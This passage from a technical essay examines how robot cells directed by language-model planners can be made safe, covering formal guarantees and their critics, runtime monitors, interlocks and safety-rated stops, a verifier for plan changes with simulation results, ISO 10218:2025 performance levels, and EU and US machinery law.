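The proposal allows for an imperfect world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pin-and-gear plan has twelve events. With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee for one cycle is about 98.8 per cent. If the cell runs 500 cycles a day, the guarantee for the day is 0.25 per cent. The real chance of a safe day could be far higher, but the proof would not establish that. A 99 per cent guarantee for the day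 would require the model to be wrong in no more than about one event in 600,000.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

In passages that Ammann quotes from a 2024 critique of the proposal, Andrew Dickson argues that any proof would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this did not guarantee anything about the landing, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson also objects that a physical guarantee needs detailed data about the starting conditions and could hold only for short periods. And someone who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them.

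Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model can be accurate without being exact. A model might contain only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is always true, a proof can rely on it even if nobody can predict the exact temperature or knows every detail of the starting conditions. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can happen and some things that cannot.

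Over-approximation can cause the check to reject safe plans. If the model lets a dropped pin land anywhere in the cell, any later arm movement might hit it, and no plan will pass. Somebody has to establish how far pins actually roll. Ammann illustrates the difficulty with a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, using three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified limit on its error, which a proof would need.

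Ammann thinks the short time limit matters less if the system switches to a safe mode whenever it cannot verify its next period of operation. Cryptographic authentication could tie a proof to a particular machine if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Martinez Suñe replies that Dickson attacks too strong a claim, because the approach does not require a zero failure rate.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted but was not persuaded. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using AI to write verified software but considers proofs about biology far beyond current science. A comment on Ammann's post adds that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are needed. This is a fair criticism of the wider programme. The same comment says that monitoring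 a system during operation would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. That seems wrong for a conditional guarantee, since a monitor can check whether the premises still hold.

Safeguarded AI, the best-known project to build such systems, has since moved towards software. Dalrymple launched it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an interview about the change, ARIA (2025) reports that the team had expected to fund a dedicated machine-learning group but thought it would probably find no suitable applicant. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a new focus on mathematical assurance tools and cybersecurity, and attributes it to rapid progress in AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the aim as a toolkit that AI agents can use to produce formally verified work at scale. ARIA does not present the change as a concession to the critics, but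 the model premise is easier to secure for software because the verifier can often analyse the program itself.

### Does a fence make the difference?

A fenced robot cell is close to the kind of domain both sides consider suitable. Ammann recommends the approach where the science is well understood and the outcome does not depend on individual people's choices. Many cells would also count as what Hatfield-Dodds calls "well-understood closed domains."

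Several of Dickson's objections are much weaker for the pin-and-gear cell. Its starting state consists of perhaps a dozen facts, such as whether the grippers are empty, the arms are in their home positions and the board is clear. Sensors can confirm most of these before each cycle. The short time limit is also acceptable, because each cycle ends where the next one begins. "Two arms touched" is also much easier to define than the harm a chatbot might do.

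The fence does not prevent a slipping gripper, a worn fixture or a faulty sensor. People still enter the cell to clear jams and do maintenance, often just before a restart that the original check did not cover.

A camera can bring some of the uncertainty of an open environment into a locked cell. If a neural network decides whether the part on the tray is a pin, the plan model depends on that answer. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) describes how verification methods struggle to connect neural perception with symbolic reasoning and system-wide guarantees. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) notes that guarantees often break when the real system or its surroundings differ from the model.

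A factory uses a language model because its products change, and each new product can bring parts with different shapes, weights and ways of failing. A formal model that covered everything the cell could do last week may not cover what the cell can do with this week's parts.

One compromise is to let the language model use only tasks, parts and locations whose effects and failures an engineer has already modelled. Samani and Atkeson call this limiting the model's latitude, and they stress that something other than the language model has to enforce the limit. Other requests would go to an engineer, so the factory would lose some of the flexibility it wanted. A slightly longer pin might be allowed, but a gear coated with adhesive would have to wait until someone had modelled what happens when it sticks to the gripper.

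## Protection during execution, and what standards and law require

Even if a factory limits the language model to tasks an engineer has modelled, the model of the cell leaves out whatever the engineer did not think of. A hose can burst, or a technician can reach over a barrier to free a jammed part. Protection against such events has to work while the robots are moving and should not require anyone to have predicted the cause. For example, a light curtain stops an arm when something breaks its beam, whether that is a hand or a dropped gear.

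### Monitoring the trace that actually happens

A runtime monitor is a program that watches execution and intervenes when the robots break a rule or are about to. It can use the same rule automata as the checker, but it follows only the trace being executed. If an operator has deleted the link between the two placing tasks and robot B tries to start placing while robot A is still at the board, the monitor can block the command. SafeGate reuses its contracts this way during execution.

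A monitor relies on the events that the controllers report. If robot A reports a dropped pin as delivered, the monitor treats the ordering rule as satisfied and allows robot B to leave. The monitor also can't block a movement that has already finished, so if that movement is the first sign of trouble, it can only react.

The completion rule is difficult to monitor because robots can stand still for an hour without breaking it. To make this failure detectable, an engineer has to add a deadline, such as requiring both parts to reach the board within 60 seconds of the first pick.

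The monitor can also fail. Engineers often guard against a frozen computer with a heartbeat, a pulse that the monitor must send several times a second for the robots to keep moving. But a heartbeat won't detect that a monitor has loaded outdated rules, because the monitor will still send its pulses on time.

### Interlocks and safety-rated stops

An interlock connects a guard, such as a gate in the fence, to the robots' controls. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires an interlock to prevent dangerous movements from starting until the gate is closed, and to give a stop command when the gate opens. If a component of the interlocked guard is missing or fails, the machine must stop or be prevented from starting. The interlock works the same way regardless of the plan or why someone opened the gate.

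If the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop and a person walks in at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers almost 1.3 metres before it stops. If someone could reach the danger in that time, the regulation also requires a lock that keeps the gate closed until the risk has passed.

An interlock detects only the position of the gate, so a colleague can close the gate and restart the cell while a technician is kneeling behind robot A. The regulation therefore requires that the operator can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the controls prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. People also defeat interlocks, for instance by taping a magnet to the switch so they can work with the gate open.

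The stop command triggers a safety-rated stop, meaning engineers have built the whole chain from sensor to brakes to a stated level of reliability. A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically when it detects a problem, while a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Either can fail to prevent harm if the arm is carrying more weight or moving faster than the designers assumed, because it then travels further before it stops. Harm is also possible if robot A halts over the board but robot B, on a separate circuit, keeps moving and drives the gear into it. The regulation requires stop controls to also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous.

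### When stopping is not enough

If someone opens the gate while robot A is carrying the pin, the arm stops in mid-air. This is safe only if the gripper keeps holding the pin. A suction gripper that loses its vacuum when it loses power will drop the part, which matters more with a car door than with a pin. The regulation requires that no piece the machine holds can fall, even after a power failure. Designers can use spring-closed grippers, and joint brakes that engage when the power goes off.

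Some hazards continue after a robot stops. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the international robotics standards committee, describes contacts in which a robot clamps a person's hand and the person cannot pull away. Stopping the arm keeps the force from rising, but the hand remains trapped. If two arms carry one long part, stopping only one arm can twist the part or pull it out of a gripper.

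The regulation says an emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger or allow protective movements. For example, an arm might back away a few centimetres to release a trapped hand. The 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 also requires a normal stop for uses such as the end of a shift. This stop should not release the load unintentionally.

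Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for cases where someone withdraws a robot's authorisation to continue, which the article distinguishes from a fault or a hazard. Suppose an engineer discovers that the plan for the pin and the gear is based on a wrong formula and withdraws approval while robot A is pushing the pin into the board. If nobody is near, the best exit may be to finish the insertion and pull the arm back. If the robot has to stop because a gate is open, the same movement could injure someone. The right exit therefore depends on both what the robot is doing and why it has to stop.

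Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the result with the approved exit. A team could instead withdraw it in each of the 29 states of the fully repaired pin-and-gear plan. Some states would need several tests. During "Place pin", for example, the pin may be above its hole, halfway in or fully seated. The engineer can also add the exits to the plan model, so the checker can confirm that every state has an exit and that no exit breaks a rule.

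### Checking each change before it takes effect

When a robot cell stops partway through a plan, a language model may propose how to continue. Tang and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications designed a system in which a program must check every such proposal before it takes effect.

The system maintains two records. The task forest stores the tasks, their subtasks and the status of each. The blackboard stores the current situation, including the robots' remaining energy, who has reserved each workstation, and temporary restrictions such as a blocked aisle. At every decision, the system uses both records to recalculate the dependencies between tasks.

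A language model, an optimisation program or a simple rule can propose a change, such as assigning a task, postponing it or repairing part of the plan. None of them can write to the records directly. A deterministic verifier first applies six tests.

| Test | What would make a proposal fail |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | A task would start before its predecessors have finished |
| Capability | The chosen robots cannot do the task |
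| Energy | A robot would fall below its reserve |
| Timing | The task would clash with existing commitments |
| Resources | Two tasks would hold the same workstation at once |
| Boundary | The change would affect protected work or bypass a safety hold |

A proposal must pass all six. The system picks the passing proposal with the lowest cost and updates both records in one indivisible step, so no other program reads a partial update.

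Repairs may also change only the tasks in a limited region around the failure. Suppose robot A's gripper jams with the pin inside, while a third robot is packing finished boards on another bench. The region contains the jammed task and every task connected to it, directly or through other tasks, by a hard link such as a required order or a shared resource. It therefore includes the gear's tasks but not the packing. If no proposed repair passes, an optimisation program looks for one in the same region. If that also fails, the system marks the work as blocked or deferred. The limit protects less in a small cell, because when hard links connect every task, the region is the whole plan.

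### The invariance proposition

Tang and colleagues prove that a verified change preserves the constraints that the verifier checks. Let F and B be the task forest and blackboard before a change p, and F′ and B′ the same records afterwards. I = 1 means that the records satisfy the modelled constraints, and Ω(p) = 1 means that p passes all six tests. Then

I(F, B) = 1 and Ω(p) = 1  →  I(F′, B′) = 1

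If the records satisfy the constraints at the start and every change passes the tests, the records will still satisfy the constraints after any number of changes. This holds because the tests cover exactly these constraints and each update is indivisible, so one record never changes without the other.

The proposition is nearly true by construction, so its practical value depends on its main assumption, that the records are never more optimistic than reality. Recorded energy must not exceed the true amount, every active reservation must be on the blackboard, and tasks recorded as finished must be finished. This assumption is a version of the execution premise behind a passed check, and the dropped pin violates both in the same way. Pessimistic records preserve the guarantee but slow production, for example when a robot waits for a free fixture that is recorded as occupied.

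Tang and colleagues state that the proposition does not claim physical safety or the best possible allocation.

### Results in a simulated factory and on construction sites

The factory simulation had 12 robots, shared workstations, and 72 tasks, from restocking to assembly and shipping. The researchers ran it five times with different random events. They compared the full system with a task graph that never changes, two reduced versions of the system, and their own reproductions of two earlier methods, DART-DAG and LiP-LP. The table gives averages per run.

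| Method | Audited completion | Invalid changes | Reservation conflicts | Disruptions of protected work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified blackboard | 93.1% | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Repairs may change the whole plan | 77.5% | 1.4 | 0 | 42.2 |
| DART-DAG | 55.0% | 200.4 | 222.0 | 0 |
| LiP-LP | 55.0% | 132.6 | 157.4 | 0 |
| Fixed task graph | 17.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Audited completion is the share of tasks finished, minus penalties for violations. Every method except the fixed graph finished essentially all its tasks, so counting only finished tasks would have shown no difference between the others.

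The zeros in the first row show that the verifier works as intended, but they are less impressive than they look because the audit counts the kinds of violation that the verifier is built to reject. The audited scores also depend on the penalties. DART-DAG made about 50 per cent more invalid changes than LiP-LP, yet both scored 55.0 per cent in every run, which suggests that the penalty has a cap. Tang and colleagues recommend that users report the raw counts.

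A larger test simulated remote construction sites with unknown obstacles and equipment faults, with 30 runs at each of two sizes. The full system completed 92.1 per cent of the work with 12 robots and 89.8 per cent with 20, again without a recorded violation. DART-DAG completed 78.4 and 59.5 per cent before penalties. The version that could change the whole plan completed as much as the full system at both sizes, but it disrupted protected work about 155 times per run with 12 robots and only twice with 20. Local repair was therefore much more beneficial with 12 robots.

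The researchers also tested the 12-robot scenario with parts of the system removed. Without the verifier, audited completion fell only from 92.1 to 90.2 per cent, but the system accepted an average of 27 invalid changes per run. Without the ability to restructure the affected tasks, completion fell to 59.3 per cent. In this test, completion depended much more on restructuring than on the verifier, which mainly kept the records valid.

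Verification is also slow. In a separate timing test with 20 robots, it took about 150 of the 154 seconds the system spent on decisions in an average run. The simulations did not include actuator faults, drifting position estimates, false detections or poor wireless connections. The paper reports no results for proposals written by a language model, so it does not show how often the verifier would reject them or whether enough useful ones would pass.

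### Reliability ratings under ISO 10218:2025

The verifier in that system lacks the reliability rating that a safety function must have. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

The main standard for robot cells is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robots, and Part 2 covers complete applications and cells. The 2011 edition required the same rating for nearly all safety functions. As IBF Solutions explains, Part 2 now gives almost every conceivable safety function of a robot cell its own default rating.

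| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions stop | PL c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the safeguard controls stop | PL d |
| Enabling function | Protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | No faster than 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

The enabling function is typically a switch that a technician has to keep pressed while working near a moving robot. PL stands for performance level, which runs from a to e and limits how often a function may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure means that the function would not work if someone needed it, as when a gate switch sticks in the closed position, but it is not in itself an accident. At PL c, the limit is three dangerous failures per million hours, or about one every 38 years of constant use. At PL d, it is one per million hours, or about one every 114 years.

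The emergency stop probably has the lower rating because it works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button. A cell should therefore never depend on it alone. Under the Machinery Regulation, emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them.

The ratings are defaults, and a designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment, which takes more documentation. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard now have their own class and usually need only PL b.

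### Does a plan checker count as a safety function?

Whether the plan checker is a safety function depends on what else protects people. Suppose a collision between the two arms could throw the gear over the fence and into someone walking past. If the engineer deals with this hazard by building a higher fence, a mistake by the checker can damage the robots but does not endanger the passer-by, so the checker is a quality control tool. If the engineer leaves the fence as it is because the checker rules out collisions, a mistake by the checker increases the risk of injury, so the checker is a safety function.

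A rating would be hard to obtain. Suppose a factory makes a new plan every eight hours, one plan in ten is faulty, and the checker wrongly passes one faulty plan in a thousand. It would then release a faulty plan once every 80,000 hours on average, or 12.5 times per million hours. The limit for PL d is one per million hours, so the checker could wrongly pass no more than one faulty plan in 12,500. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would mean testing the checker on about 37,500 faulty plans with no wrong passes. The comparison is rough, because performance levels describe failures of the function itself and not every faulty plan causes a collision.

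Assessors use other evidence as well as testing. For hardware, they calculate failure rates from component data. Software does not wear out, so assessors examine how developers specified, reviewed and tested it, and how they control changes. For a plan checker, the assessment would have to include the formulas, the model of the cell, the computer and the mechanism that blocks a rejected plan. Assessing a small proof-checking program instead of the full search would reduce the work, but the model of the cell would remain the hardest part to support with evidence.

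Keeping the checker out of the safety case is usually simpler. The fence, interlocks and protective stops then have to keep people safe even if the checker passes the worst possible plan. The checker still reduces equipment damage, lost production and how often the safety functions have to act.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A robot cell with a language-model planner and conventional stops belongs to the second group. The document is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but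 sets no requirements.

A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to go further, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a final draft numbered TS 42119-3, is closer to plan checking. It gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems, including by formal methods and simulation, but it covers AI systems in general and does not assign performance levels to plan checkers.

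### EU law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It places duties on manufacturers, including companies that build machinery for their own use. It exempts machinery specially made for research and temporary use in laboratories, but not production cells. The exemption probably covers some of the cells in which language models now direct robots.

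A cell that follows a standard officially listed by the EU is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission listed the new ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, so manufacturers should check whether it is also listed under the new regulation.

The regulation requires that errors in control logic not lead to hazardous situations, regardless of who or what wrote the logic. It adds requirements for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operates with varying levels of autonomy. Such machinery must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so a language model that never changes but writes a new plan for each product is a borderline case. A cautious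 manufacturer could meet the task and movement requirement anyway, with a fixed list of permitted tasks and a safety-rated limit on where each arm can move.

The strictest procedure, assessment by an independent body, applies only when a self-evolving system that uses machine learning also performs a safety function. According to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions will need this assessment, although the regulation's wording mentions only self-evolving behaviour.

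| Component | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Language model that plans production, with independent stops protecting people | Not a safety function, but the general rules for control systems apply |
| Conventional plan checker that prevents damage and delays | The same |
| Conventional plan checker that replaces a safeguard for people | Safety function; independent assessment may be necessary if the manufacturer does not fully apply listed standards |
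| Person detector that keeps learning and triggers the protective stop | Safety function with compulsory independent assessment |

The regulation also treats a new plan as a substantial modification if it creates a hazard that the manufacturer did not foresee and the cell needs an extra guard that requires changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory that expects to change products often therefore has good reason to define from the start which plans the cell may run.

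### AI requirements due by August 2028

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved its requirements for such AI into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

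The same law narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The law's introduction explains that this excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, which fits a model that only plans production. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a planner may still count as a safety component if a bad plan could make two arms collide. The manufacturer would have a much stronger case against that classification if the arms had independent collision protection.

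Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article from August 2026, argues that the change leaves safety-related AI in machinery without equivalent binding rules for two years. The objection is partly right. The Machinery Regulation has some rules for self-evolving systems, but none as detailed as the AI Act's on matters such as training data. However, the July law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind only if the delegated acts are late or weak. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, similarly says that the effect will depend on what these acts contain.

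In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission also plans to request separate standards for machinery that uses AI.

### Practice in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, which manufacturers must satisfy before selling a robot cell. Federal law puts most of the duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for industrial robots, but it requires employers to guard dangerous machines, isolate energy sources during maintenance and protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The technical requirements are similar to Europe's because the American robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025,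 is the national version of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. American engineers could therefore use the same default performance levels as European engineers, and they have the same reason not to rely on the plan checker to keep people safe.
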